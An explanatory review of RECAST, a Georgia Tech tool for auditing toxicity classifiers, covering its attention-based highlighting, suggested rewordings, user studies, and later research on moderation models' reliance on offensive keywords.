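# RECAST: an interactive tool from Polo Chau's group for auditing toxicity detection models

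## What RECAST is and how it works

RECAST is a web tool for examining toxicity classifiers, the models that many websites use to score how likely a comment is to be rude, abusive or hateful. Users type in text and see the score change with each edit. The tool underlines the words the classifier weighs most heavily and suggests other wordings that would lower the score. Austin Wright, Omar Shaikh, Polo Chau, Diyi Yang and four colleagues at Georgia Tech and the email marketing company Mailchimp built RECAST.

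Wright, Shaikh and colleagues (2021) built RECAST in response to a common complaint that platforms that filter comments by score rarely tell the writer why a comment disappeared. They surveyed 100 social media users in the United States. Among those who had lost a post, 36% said that automated systems often or always gave them feedback, while 52% said the same of human moderators. Without feedback, a writer cannot tell whether the model caught an insult, misread slang or reacted to a single word.

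One of the most widely used toxicity classifiers is Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. A website sends it a text and gets back a score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) puts the service's peak traffic at 500 million requests a day and names the New York Times and Vox Media among the publishers that built it into their comment systems. The paper also notes that the score reflects the model's confidence that a comment is toxic, assuming that half of all comments are, rather than how severe the comment is. Perspective API will close on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites lower demand for a standalone tool now that AI has advanced. RECAST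 does not depend on the service, because its developers trained their own classifier.

RECAST was designed to give users recourse, meaning a practical way to change or contest an automated decision. A person whose comment a filter has blocked might reword it or complain that the filter is wrong, and both are easier if they know what triggered the filter.

Three published accounts describe the tool. Wright, Ahmed and colleagues presented an early version in a January 2020 preprint, *RECAST: Interactive Auditing of Automatic Toxicity Detection Models*. A short abstract from 2020 has the same title. The full paper of 2021 adds the user studies and has a new subtitle, "Enabling User Recourse and Interpretability of Toxicity Detection Models with Interactive Visualization". The preprint and the full paper have the same eight authors.

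### The classifier behind the tool

RECAST's classifier is a version of BERT, a 2018 language model that learned general patterns of English from a large body of text. Wright and colleagues trained it further on comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors argue about articles. Jigsaw had released 312,735 such comments, labeled by human annotators, for a 2017 contest on the data science site Kaggle. The labels are toxic, severe toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate. Wright and colleagues used only the toxic label, since they regarded the other five as subsets of it. The preprint version used DistilBERT, a smaller and faster relative of BERT.

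RECAST's model has a reported ROC-AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.982. ROC-AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so RECAST's model misranks about 18 in every thousand such pairs. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The leading Kaggle entry, a large combination of models, reached 0.989, and logistic regression, a far simpler method, reached 0.963.

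These figures describe performance on Wikipedia comments, where the authors acknowledge that most of the abuse is explicit. The training data contain few remarks like "you're smart for a girl", which has no insulting word. The authors chose the data because Perspective API draws on similar data, which they believed made the model a fair stand-in for systems in actual use. Their comparison lists four other Kaggle methods but gives no figure for Perspective API itself, so the case that the two models are alike rests on their similar data.

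### From score to suggested rewording

RECAST shows the classifier's score as a plain bar above the text, from 0 to 100. The score is the model's estimated probability, in per cent, that the text is toxic. Users can also select part of the text to see the score for that part alone. The interface deliberately resembles a spellchecker's, as people in the authors' survey had requested.

Under each word runs a line whose darkness depends on attention. BERT processes a text in layers, and each layer contains several "attention heads" that work side by side. For every word, a head computes how well that word matches each word in the text and turns the matches into positive weights that add up to 1. These weights set how much each word contributes to the next step of the computation. BERT also adds a special marker to every text, and the toxicity score comes from the marker's final representation.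 RECAST takes the weights that run from this marker to each word in the last layer and averages them over the heads:

attention(i) = (1/H) × Σₕ Aₕ(marker, i)

Here H is the number of heads, and Aₕ(marker, i) is the weight that head h gives to word i.

RECAST also highlights some words in yellow to show that it has an alternative wording for them. To be highlighted, a word must have attention above 0.2 and at least one substitute that passes the following procedure.

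1. RECAST looks up the word's 10 nearest neighbours in a word embedding, a table that represents words as lists of numbers so that words with similar uses lie close together.
2. It hides the word and has a BERT language model predict what could fill the gap. The 20 likeliest fillers join the list, for at most 30 candidates.
3. It scores each candidate on its own and drops those that score 0.4 or more, which is 40 on the tool's scale.
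4. It puts each remaining candidate into the text and drops those that fail to lower the score of the whole.

The survivors appear in a ranked pop-up when the user hovers over the word, and one click makes the replacement.

The second step was new in 2021. The preprint version relied on the embedding Word2Vec alone, and Wright and colleagues found that its substitutes sometimes made little grammatical sense. (In the 2021 paper, they name GloVe when describing the algorithm but Word2Vec in the discussion.) They had also planned to use a second model to compare the edited sentence's meaning with the original's, but the published algorithm has no such step. It relies on BERT's predictions for fluency, and the user has to judge whether the new sentence still means the same thing.

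A comment from the authors' own studies shows the procedure at work: "Would you both shut up, you don't run wikipedia, especially a stupid kid." All the numbers that follow are invented for illustration. Suppose the comment scores 94, with attention of 0.34 on "stupid" and 0.22 on "kid". Both words pass the first test, and RECAST looks for substitutes. For "stupid" it might find these:

| Candidate | Score alone | Score of whole comment | Outcome |
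|---|---|---|---|
| dumb | 81 | 93 | dropped, too toxic alone |
| bad | 18 | 95 | dropped, whole score does not fall |
| silly | 33 | 78 | offered |
| young | 4 | 69 | offered |

If no candidate survives for "kid", the word keeps its underline but gets no highlight. This matches the paper's screenshot, in which "kid" has only an underline. The paper's explanation is that aiming the abuse at a child adds to the toxicity.

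If the user picks "young", the score falls to 69. Much of the remaining toxicity comes from "shut up", two words that are harmless separately. The user can select the whole phrase, and RECAST then hides its words together, generates replacements for the group, and ranks them by the toxicity that remains. Choosing "calm down" might lower the comment's score to 20. A lower score does not guarantee that the two Wikipedia editors who received the comment would find it kinder, and the authors tested that question with human raters.

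Users can report classifier mistakes in a feedback box below the text. In the research version, these reports go to the developers. A platform using RECAST was meant to receive them instead and could retrain its model on them. The tool by itself helps people change a comment, but contesting a decision still requires someone at the platform to read the report and act on it.

### How far attention explains the score

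The underlines are useful only if attention picks out the right words. Wright and colleagues call it a "rough and weak proxy" for explanation, and they checked it against an established alternative, integrated gradients. That method starts from a blank input x′ and moves in small steps towards the real input x. Along the way it adds up how strongly the classifier's score F responds to each part i of the input:

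IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dt

A word with a large total has had a large influence on the score, relative to the blank.

The two methods produce numbers on different scales, so the team aligned their cut-offs. They set the attention cut-off at 0.2 by hand and found that this was the 90th percentile of attention values in a sample of 7,979 texts. They then used the gradient value at the same percentile, 0.02, as the second cut-off, so each method flagged roughly the top tenth of words. Some of the authors also marked the toxic words in 50 comments, and the team compared all three sets of flags.

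Attention had an average overlap of 0.87 ± 0.07 with the human flags, and integrated gradients had 0.86 ± 0.06, so the two performed about equally well. On the larger sample, which had no human flags, the two methods had an overlap of 0.82 with each other. RECAST uses attention because it is faster. Attention took 99 milliseconds per batch, while integrated gradients took 1,880, which is too slow for a display that has to keep up with typing.

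The overlap figures look stronger than they are, because of the formula behind them:

overlap = |X∩Y| / min(|X|, |Y|)

X and Y are the two sets of flagged words. The formula divides the number of words they share by the size of the smaller set. Suppose a person marks "shut", "up" and "stupid" in the comment above. A method that flags all 12 different words in the comment shares three words with the person, and the smaller set has three, so the overlap is 3/3 = 1. A method that flags only "stupid" also scores 1/1 = 1. A method can therefore flag far too many words, or far too few, without lowering its score. A stricter measure, intersection over union, divides the number of shared words by the number that appear in either set and would give 0.25 and 0.33. The authors also chose their cut-offs to match human annotation and describe no separate set of comments for that tuning, which may have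 inflated the result further.

Later work on hate speech uses the stricter measure and finds much lower agreement. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), a model's attention matched human highlights at only 0.019 on a score based on intersection over union. Training the model to attend to the words people had marked raised the score to as high as 0.572. The data and set-up differ from RECAST's, so these results do not refute its 0.87, but they give reason to doubt that untrained attention generally falls on the words people would mark. People also agree only moderately on which words to mark. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) report agreement of 0.49 for a standard English collection, on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance. Compared with such a collection, the fifty comments marked by RECAST's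 own designers are a weak reference.

A deeper problem is that an explanation that matches human flags is plausible to people but may still misdescribe what the model does. Researchers debated this at length in 2019. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that attention often correlated only weakly with gradient-based measures of importance, and that very different attention weights could yield the same prediction. In one negative film review, the model had put much of its attention weight on "waste". When Jain and Wallace moved the weight to other words, chiefly "was", the output stayed at 0.01.

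Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that this experiment altered the attention weights separately for each text, without regard to the trained parameters that normally produce them. They instead trained whole models to make the same predictions with different attention weights. This worked for some tasks, but the resulting weights usually worked poorly when used in a second, simpler model. On film reviews, the simpler model reached an accuracy score (F1) of 0.905 with ordinary attention weights and 0.700 with the deliberately different ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention offers one of several possible explanations, and that whether it suffices depends on whether the reader wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one.

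Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested attention more directly by deleting parts of the input at the attention layer. Removing the most attended part usually had more effect than removing a random one, but in the vast majority of cases the model's decision did not change. They described attention as a noisy predictor of importance.

All three studies worked mainly with older recurrent networks rather than BERT, but more recent assessments extend the caution to models of BERT's type. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) repeats the point that different sets of attention weights can produce the same output. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) treats attention maps as a good source of hypotheses, which researchers must then test by changing something and observing the effect. *Training-Time Explainability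 for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (Qureshi, Khan and colleagues, 2026) suggests why such testing matters for a tool like RECAST. On English posts, attention matched human highlights better than integrated gradients did (0.38 against 0.28, by intersection over union), but deleting the words picked by integrated gradients lowered the model's confidence more (by 0.74, against 0.60 for attention). Qureshi and colleagues had trained each model to bring the method in question closer to human highlights, so their figures do not apply directly to RECAST, whose authors ran no deletion test.

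In two of the preprint's examples, the model's attention falls on unexpected words. The sentence "I hate you" scored 70, with most of the weight on "I". The authors interpret this to mean that "hate" alone is harmless and that a subject who hates makes the phrase toxic, though few readers would point to "I". In the other example, a user replaced "idiotic" with "nonsensical", and the model then gave more attention to "video" than to the remaining insult, "moron".

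RECAST is less exposed to this problem than a static display of attention because its live score allows the kind of test that Kadem and Zheng call for. A user who doubts an underline can change the word and see whether the score moves. The substitution procedure runs the same test before it suggests a replacement. Attention determines only which words the procedure considers, so its errors are mostly omissions. A word that drives the score but has attention below 0.2 gets no highlight, and the user has to find it by hand.

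### The risk of misuse

RECAST helps people lower a toxicity score, so it can also help them get abuse past a filter. The authors raised this risk in the preprint, noting that RECAST sometimes suggests wordings that score lower but are as offensive as the original. They judged the risk worth taking because the same examples expose flaws that developers could fix. In the 2021 paper, they added that people who want to get around filters already do so by trial and error, and that RECAST is for users acting in good faith.

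In RECAST, a substitute must have a toxicity score below 0.4 on its own and lower the score of the whole text. The authors also report controls for explicit hate speech and for comments beyond repair. All of these safeguards rely on automatic detection. Because the two score limits use the classifier's own scores, they cannot stop an offensive phrase that the classifier wrongly rates as harmless, which is the case that worried the authors.

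The other safeguards concern access. Wright, Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge in *RECAST*, the tool's code repository, that some suggestions are still toxic to human readers. They ask users to complete a form agreeing not to use RECAST maliciously to get around deployed classifiers. They also withheld the trained model, which an author sends to people who complete the form. However, the code is open and the Wikipedia comments are public, and they note that users can train their own model.

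## What users reported about the classifier's reliance on single words

Many people who tried RECAST concluded that its classifier judges a comment more by certain words than by its meaning. This leads the classifier to flag some harmless comments as toxic (false positives) and miss some toxic ones (false negatives).

Wright and colleagues had already heard complaints about crude automated moderation in a survey that preceded the tool. They surveyed 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. All had Reddit and Twitter accounts, two thirds were men, and 62% noticed toxic language online often or always. Wright and colleagues do not report how many respondents had had a post removed, so the margin of error on the figures for feedback (36% from automated systems, 52% from human moderators) is unknown.

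In response to an open question, 36 users strongly supported moderation and 31 were very skeptical of any. Many of the neutral users distrusted automated systems in particular, and one complained that such tools remove "quality content instead of toxic ones". When asked what would help, people described something like autocorrect that could "suggest other words", an appeals process, and a way to report the tool's own mistakes. Many others were hostile to the whole idea, which they saw as censorship.

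In a pilot with 18 people, users of RECAST rated its usefulness at 4.4 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.6 in a control group, but Wright and colleagues do not treat this difference as a firm result. For the main study, they recruited 50 more Mechanical Turk workers, who edited four comments in an ordinary text editor, watched a video about RECAST, and then edited four more with it. Afterwards, 78% agreed that the tool was easy to use (±12 percentage points, at 95% confidence), 70% that it helped reduce a comment's toxicity (±13), and 80% that it helped them understand the criterion for labeling comments as toxic (±11).

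These margins cover only sampling error in a sample of 50. Paid participants who have just watched a video about a tool may well rate it favorably out of politeness, which the margins do not cover. The statement about reducing toxicity is also ambiguous. Participants saw the classifier's score fall as they typed, but they had no way of knowing how other readers would judge their edits.

### What participants wrote

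Wright and colleagues also asked participants to describe in their own words how language gets labeled as toxic or benign, partly to guard against overly positive ratings. Many pointed to single words. One wrote that comments get their label from "individual words with a negative connotation", and another that the model picks "keywords that can be considered highly offensive". A third thought the model flags slurs and also words that often appear near them. Two participants criticized the treatment of slang. One thought slang and curse words counted for more than negative opinions, and the other thought the tool wrongly labels slang as toxic, which bears on dialect bias.

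The most thorough answer came from a participant who observed that people can "write terrible things in cordial proper language" and can also be kind in crude language, then tested one sentence of each type. An affectionate sentence that began "I love this motherfucker, I'd take a bullet for him" scored 100, while "I genuinely hope you just don't wake up tomorrow" scored 2.

The test shows that the classifier makes both kinds of error with high confidence. It does not show how often they happen, because the participant chose the sentences to trick the model. It also does not isolate the cause, since the first sentence contains an expletive but also mentions a bullet. Replacing only the expletive with "man" would show how much that word contributed to the score. This check would take seconds in RECAST, but Wright and colleagues report no follow-up.

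The comment about a video in the January 2020 preprint fits the keyword explanation less well. After "idiotic" was removed, the model gave more attention to "video" than to "moron", the word a simple search for insults would have picked out. Wright and colleagues attribute this to idiosyncrasies in the model and its training data. Attention is too rough a measure to settle whether the classifier relies on keywords, but the example suggests that it does more than look for insults. It could still give some words so much weight that the rest of the sentence hardly matters.

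The written answers are limited as evidence. Wright and colleagues quote six of them and give no tally of the rest. They asked the question only after people had used the tool, so it is unclear how much participants learned from RECAST and how much they already believed about automated moderation. The interface may also have shaped the answers, because it underlines individual words and mostly offers replacements one word at a time. People would therefore tend to describe a word-based criterion even if the model relied heavily on context.

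The 80% figure measures how many people felt that they understood the classifier, but people can feel this and still predict its scores badly. The study did not include a stronger test of understanding, which would ask people to predict the scores of new comments and compare their accuracy with that of people who had never used the tool.

### Why the training data encourage keyword reliance

The training data give good independent reason to think the participants were right. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that their Wikipedia data focus on explicit hate speech, which insults people through particular words and phrases such as "stupid" and "shut up". Learning those words improves a model's performance on such data much more than learning the exceptions does.

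A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a training set has 10,000 comments, of which 1,000 are toxic, and a certain expletive appears in 300 of the toxic comments and 15 of the harmless ones. The probability that a comment with this word is toxic is then

P(toxic | expletive) = 300 / (300 + 15) ≈ 0.95

Training adjusts the model to reduce its average error over all the comments. Giving the expletive a high score is right for 300 comments and wrong for 15, and the model has only those 15 to learn what friendly swearing looks like. The model can also make the opposite error and miss cruelty that is politely worded. If only 20 of the 1,000 toxic comments contain no insulting word, a model can miss all 20 and still catch 98% of the toxic comments.

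Ordinary testing would not expose the weakness, because the test comments come from the same source and contain the same mixture as the training comments. A classifier with a ROC-AUC of 0.982 can therefore give a score of 2 to a wish for someone's death. The Kaggle results are consistent with this, since logistic regression reached 0.963 on this task, and entries of that type usually count words and ignore their order. If this one did, word counts alone were nearly enough to rank the comments correctly.

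BERT may be part of the problem. In the preprint, Wright and colleagues cite research showing that BERT tends to overlook negation. A classifier built on it might therefore rate a comment as more toxic for containing "stupid" even when the comment says "not stupid".

A natural remedy is to train on examples of implicit toxicity, such as stereotypes and backhanded compliments. Gunturi, Ding and Rho (2023) did this in *ToxVis*. They cite RECAST and built a similar interactive tool, but theirs classifies text as explicitly hateful, implicitly hateful or not hateful. They drew their training data from three existing collections, including a set of microaggressions from Tumblr. They checked a sample by hand and removed mislabeled items, which left 14,473 posts.

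ToxVis lets users compare three models side by side. For RoBERTa and XLNet, it uses integrated gradients to color each word by its contribution to the result. For OpenAI's GPT-3, the researchers asked the model to list the words that contributed most. Accuracy was 82% for RoBERTa, 79% for XLNet and 98% for GPT-3. These figures cover all three classes together, so they do not measure how many implicitly hateful posts each model missed.

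Gunturi and colleagues report no user study, so it remains unclear whether their display helps people. Coloring words suits explicit abuse better than implicit abuse such as "you're smart for a girl", which has no single word to color.

### Audits by users of Perspective API

RECAST's users tested one sentence at a time. For *End-User Audits* (2022), Lam, Gordon and colleagues built a tool called IndieLabel to let people without technical training find broader patterns. According to *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), the user first rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". IndieLabel then uses these ratings, along with many other people's ratings in the original training data, to predict how the user would rate a much larger set of comments.

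The user then picks a topic, such as a group of related insults, and sees a chart of where Perspective API's scores match the predicted ratings and where they differ. Finally, the user selects examples and writes a report for the developers. Auditing several topics takes about half an hour.

Lam and colleagues report that seventeen people tried IndieLabel on Perspective API, reproducing problems that experts had already documented and finding others that had received little attention. The less-studied problems included veiled hate that the system missed and reclaimed slurs (slurs that members of the insulted group use with pride or affection) that it flagged too readily. RECAST's participant found the same two errors with a pair of sentences. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) found that newer moderation models still handle reclaimed slurs badly.

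The agreement is some evidence because the two groups used different tools and tested different classifiers. It also fits the training-data explanation, since both classifiers learned from similar comments. IndieLabel's charts are better evidence of a pattern than a single striking example, although they use predictions based on only about 20 real ratings per person.

The audits also showed that people can disagree about what counts as an error. Stanford HAI describes a disagreement over a slur for people with intellectual disabilities. Some participants objected to it only as an insult aimed at someone, while others thought it should never be used in their community. If a classifier flagged every use of the word, only the first group would consider some of those flags mistakes.

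### Whether newer language models share the problem

In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested eleven large language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on comments that human annotators had judged harmless. They used GPT-4o-mini to identify the comments that contained an offensive term. All eleven models wrongly flagged these comments more often than the rest, even though the models had learned from far more varied text than Wikipedia arguments.

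Wang and colleagues give counts for GPT-4o on three collections: IsHate (posts from several platforms), SBIC (posts from Reddit, Twitter and hate sites) and Civil Comments (comments from news sites). The percentages below are calculated from those counts and apply to a prompt that asked for a plain yes or no.

| Collection | Harmless comments flagged, with offensive term | Harmless comments flagged, without | Share of all false positives without offensive term |
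|---|---|---|---|
| IsHate | 73% | 8% | 26% |
| SBIC | 36% | 7% | 42% |
| Civil Comments | 49% | 6% | 70% |

An offensive term made a false positive five to nine times as likely, but many false positives contained no such term. Wang and colleagues put the share without one at roughly half, though it varies a great deal between collections and with the prompt. When they asked for a rating from 1 to 5 and counted 4 and above as toxic, the shares fell to 15%, 32% and 52%.

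The two findings are compatible because harmless comments without offensive terms outnumber the others by about 21 to 1 in the Civil Comments sample, so even a low error rate produces many mistakes. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged the comment "Yes you are," and a tool that highlights offensive words would be of little use to the person who wrote it.

Wang and colleagues looked for other triggers and found that the topic matters too. They put a short introduction in front of each of 5,000 harmless comments. With a neutral introduction about "someone" discussing "something", GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged 1.0% of them. When the introduction attributed the same comments to a Republican discussing politics, it flagged 2.1%. GPT-4's rate rose much less, from 0.6% to 0.8%.

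More recent models still show both errors that RECAST's users described. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two older models on one rule at a time. The first rule prohibited offensive or otherwise sensitive expressions that were explicit, repeated, severe or dominant, but allowed mild or passing ones. On Civil Comments, GPT-5.2 caught 94% of the violations, but its overall accuracy was only 63%, mostly because it flagged comments that the rule allowed. At least one of the four models flagged the harmless text "Life is a bitch but every dog has its day."

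Another rule concerned intent, meaning whether the writer personally endorsed or encouraged harmful behavior. On Civil Comments, GPT-5.2 caught only 33% of the violations of this rule and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 25%. The older models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, caught more (62% and 52%) but were less accurate overall. On a collection released by OpenAI, however, GPT-5.2 caught 90% of the violations of the same rule and Gemini 80%.

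The correct answers in this study came from another model, GPT-4.1, which scored each text on six features, such as the strength of its language and the writer's support for what the text describes. Fixed formulas turned the scores into labels. Five people checked 200 examples, and their majority view matched the wording labels 82% of the time and the intent labels 84% of the time.

Some of the missed cases are also debatable. In one, the writer calls Somalis the least successful immigrants in Canada's history and asks why the country would want more of them. Zhang and colleagues count this as hostile intent. But they had asked the models about support for "real-world sensitive behaviours", and opposing immigration arguably does not qualify. The low figures for intent may therefore overstate how much hostility the models fail to recognize.

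## The experiment comparing the model's scores with human ratings

The participant's two test sentences suggested that the classifier's scores can differ sharply from human judgment. Wright and colleagues tested this on a larger scale by asking a new group of people to rate comments that others had edited with and without RECAST. The edits made with RECAST received lower toxicity scores from the classifier, but the raters generally found the edits made without it less toxic.

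### How the two stages worked

The edits came from the 50 Mechanical Turk workers who rated the tool's usability. Each made four edits without RECAST and then four with it. The pool of nine comments consisted of five Wikipedia comments from the Kaggle data and four Twitter replies from May 2020 that Twitter had hidden behind a warning about offensive content. Wright and colleagues randomized which comments appeared in each half of the session. They showed the Twitter replies with their real threads and made up a background for each Wikipedia comment, such as an experienced editor losing patience with two newcomers.

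The nine comments vary widely in severity. One Twitter user calls Elon Musk a "fucking douchebag", while a Liverpool supporter answers a stranger's opinion of a goalkeeper with "Lol what rubbish!" One of the Wikipedia comments reads, in full, "It is not redundant. You are redundant."

For the second stage, Wright and colleagues recruited 1,458 other workers as raters. They saw an original comment with two edits of it, one made with RECAST and one without, labeled only "Edit 1" and "Edit 2" in random order. Three people rated each set, scoring the toxicity of each version on a five-point scale and judging how well each edit kept the original's content and intent. The team also ran the edits through RECAST's classifier again.

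### What the classifier and the raters found

| Measure | Edited with RECAST | Edited without RECAST |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic according to the classifier | 2.4 ± 1.4% | 9.9 ± 2.6% |
| Kept the original meaning, according to raters | 60 ± 2% | 60 ± 2% |
| Toxicity according to raters | generally higher | generally lower |
| Rank correlation with the original's human-rated toxicity | 0.15 | −0.03 |

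The classifier flagged RECAST edits about a quarter as often as unaided ones. Both kinds of edit scored equally on meaning, which makes the comparison fairer because it suggests that unaided editors did not make comments gentler simply by cutting more content.

Wright and colleagues describe the human toxicity ratings in words and show the percentages only in a bar chart. They counted a version as toxic when a rater agreed or strongly agreed that it was. Their conclusion that language that is less toxic to the model "can be more toxic to humans" compares the two kinds of edit, so it does not mean that RECAST made comments worse than the originals. They write only that RECAST edits did not reliably lower human-rated toxicity, especially when the original was highly toxic.

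The correlations in the last row are Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. To compute it, one takes every pair of edits and asks whether the edit with the more toxic original is also the more toxic edit:

τ = (C − D) / √((C + D + X)(C + D + Y))

C is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in one ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the other. Without ties, a tau of 0.15 would mean that 57.5% of pairs are in the same order in both rankings, and a tau of −0.03 would mean that 48.5% are.

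Wright and colleagues interpret the difference as a trade-off. When people edited without RECAST, the toxicity of the edit was unrelated to that of the original. They often greatly improved the worst comments but sometimes made mild ones worse. With RECAST, edits stayed closer to the original level of toxicity, so fewer comments improved greatly and fewer got worse.

The statistics give this interpretation limited support. A correlation of 0.15 is weak, although the authors write that the original toxicity "heavily informed" the RECAST edits. They report p < 0.1 for it, which does not establish significance at the usual 0.05 level. For the other correlation they report p > 1, which is impossible for a probability. Perhaps they misplaced both decimal points and meant p < 0.01 and p > 0.1. Those values would fit 200 independent edits, for which a tau of 0.15 gives a p of about 0.002 and a tau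 of −0.03 gives about 0.5. Even so, the trade-off depends on the difference between the two correlations, and the authors report no test of it.

### When a measure becomes a target

Wright and colleagues explain the result with a quotation from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This idea is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. A toxicity score may track human judgment well until writers start editing their comments to lower it, which weakens the link. Wright and colleagues expect this to happen on any platform that filters by score, with or without RECAST, because only comments that score low enough stay visible.

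A simple model shows how this can happen. Let the classifier's score be s = t + e, where t is the toxicity that people perceive and e is the classifier's error. Someone who tries several wordings and keeps the one with the lowest score favors a low t, but also an error in the comment's favor. If t and e vary independently and follow bell curves, the average share of the improvement that is real is

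Var(t) / (Var(t) + Var(e))

If real toxicity (t) and the error in the score (e) vary equally, about 20 points of a 40-point fall in the score are real. Candidates that are near-synonyms for the same insult may differ little in t. If the variance of e is four times that of t, only 8 of the 40 points would be real.

An unaided editor chooses by their own sense of t, which is probably close to that of the raters. The human ratings therefore make sense if people using RECAST let the score replace their own judgment. They could have done so in several ways:

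- They may have exploited the classifier's blind spots, deliberately or not, by choosing offensive wordings that it wrongly scores as harmless.
- They may have stopped too early. A person who sees the bar drop to 10 has a reason to move on, while an unaided editor has to keep going until the comment seems civil.
- They may have swapped single words where the comment needed a rewrite. Replacing "redundant" in "You are redundant" with a milder adjective still leaves a personal jab.

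Wright and colleagues anticipated the last of these, noting that a live score may encourage "hill-climbing", a series of small changes that each lower the score. They accepted this because people in their survey wanted a tool that interfered little. One participant also complained that many comments could not be made non-toxic "without changing the entire premise".

The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because everyone who used RECAST had the score, the underlines and the suggestions together. A follow-up could give some people only the score and others only the suggestions. It could also record which suggestions people accept and at what score they stop.

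### Evidence on word swaps and full rewrites

More recent work supports the idea that changing single words is often not enough. Park (2026), in *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?*, had a language model rewrite 60 harmful texts in two ways. In one version it could change only the words marked as harmful, and in the other it could rewrite the whole sentence. Thirty-one people compared the results without knowing which was which. They preferred the full rewrite for 39 texts and the limited edit for 15, with no clear winner for the other six.

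The gap came almost entirely from the milder texts, where the full rewrite won 26 to 1. It lost 13 to 14 on the stronger texts. People who chose the full rewrite most often said that the limited edit didn't remove enough of the harm, while those who chose the limited edit most often said that the full rewrite changed too much. The division into mild and strong texts was partly Park's own, and no one checked it independently.

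However, word swaps alone do not explain RECAST's result. On the 30 texts that Park scored with Perspective API, full rewrites lowered the toxicity score more than limited edits did (by 0.53 on average, against 0.42), and people also favored the full rewrites. In RECAST's experiment, the model's scores and the human ratings disagreed. One likely reason is that RECAST selects substitutes for their effect on the score, while the limited edits in Park's study were not selected that way.

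Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, found a similar split between models and people on another task. A language model softened charged words in headlines from the liberal news channel MSNBC, such as by changing "attack" to "criticism". The 176 Republicans who read the headlines trusted the softened versions no more than the originals (a nonsignificant difference of 0.05 on a seven-point scale). Simulated Republicans, played by the same model, rated the softened versions 0.27 higher. When the model reframed whole headlines instead, trust among real conservatives rose by 0.37. However, separate raters said that reframing had changed a factual claim in 38% of their judgments, compared with 24% for the word swaps.

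RECAST's raters saw the original comment and both edits together. When Feroz and Kunst showed people original and softened headlines side by side, people rated the softened ones slightly less biased (59.4 against 63.1 out of 100). Among readers who saw only one version of each headline, the ratings did not differ significantly. People on a real website see only the comment as posted, so differences between RECAST edits and unaided edits might matter less there than in the experiment.

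### Weaknesses in the design

Participants always used RECAST second. By then, they may have become better at editing, which would favor the tool, or tired, which would count against it. Giving half of them RECAST first would have balanced these effects. *In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech* (2026) also used a fixed order, with ten people writing constructive replies to hate speech with and without AI help. The paper concludes that this order, together with low agreement among raters, rules out causal claims. Wright and colleagues do not discuss the order as a limitation or report how closely their raters agreed.

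Another concern is that the experiment used only nine comments. If RECAST handled two or three of them especially badly, they could account for much of the overall difference, and the paper gives no breakdown by comment. Participants edited the same comments so that the results would be comparable, but this meant they were editing other people's words. A stranger can easily delete an insult that the person who wrote it may want to keep. The unaided edits may therefore be gentler than the edits people would make to their own comments.

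The experiment also relied on a single classifier. The 2.4% figure comes from the model whose score participants had been watching, so it mainly shows that they managed to lower that score. Testing the edits on a second classifier would have shown whether the improvement carried over. It might not carry over even to a later version of the same system. Hartmann and colleagues report that when researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with an updated Perspective API, the number labeled toxic fell by 49%.

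The printed margins of error are probably too narrow as well, although this is an inference from the published numbers. If each of the 1,458 raters judged one set, there were 1,458 / 3 = 486 sets. But 50 people who made four edits each could produce at most 200 edits per condition, so the average edit must have appeared in more than two sets. The usual 95% margin for a proportion p among n independent items is

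1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With n = 486, this gives margins of ±1.4 points for the RECAST edits and ±2.7 for the unaided ones, almost exactly the printed values. With n = 200, it gives ±2.1 and ±4.1. The authors therefore seem to have counted an edit again each time it appeared, although the classifier always gives the same text the same score.

The difference in classifier scores remains after this correction, since the wider ranges (0.3% to 4.5% and 5.8% to 14.0%) still do not overlap. The human result is less certain, because several ratings of one edit help measure how people see that edit but give little information about how other people would have edited the comment. Edits by the same person, or of the same comment, also tend to be similar, which makes the true uncertainty even larger.

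### Toxicity scores as targets for language models

Developers of language models have used toxicity scores as targets on a much larger scale, with mixed results. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021), a DeepMind team tried three methods on a 1.4-billion-parameter model: removing high-scoring documents from its training text, discarding high-scoring outputs, and steering the model away from toxic language as it wrote. Without these methods, the model, given a toxic prompt 25 times, had an 87% chance of producing at least one continuation that Perspective API rated toxic. The strongest combinations of methods reduced this to 8%.

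Across the methods, average human toxicity ratings fell largely in line with the automatic scores, so optimizing for a classifier can also reduce toxicity as judged by people. But after strong detoxification, most of the outputs that still scored above 0.75 were false positives. Welbl and colleagues found that many of these contained identity terms.

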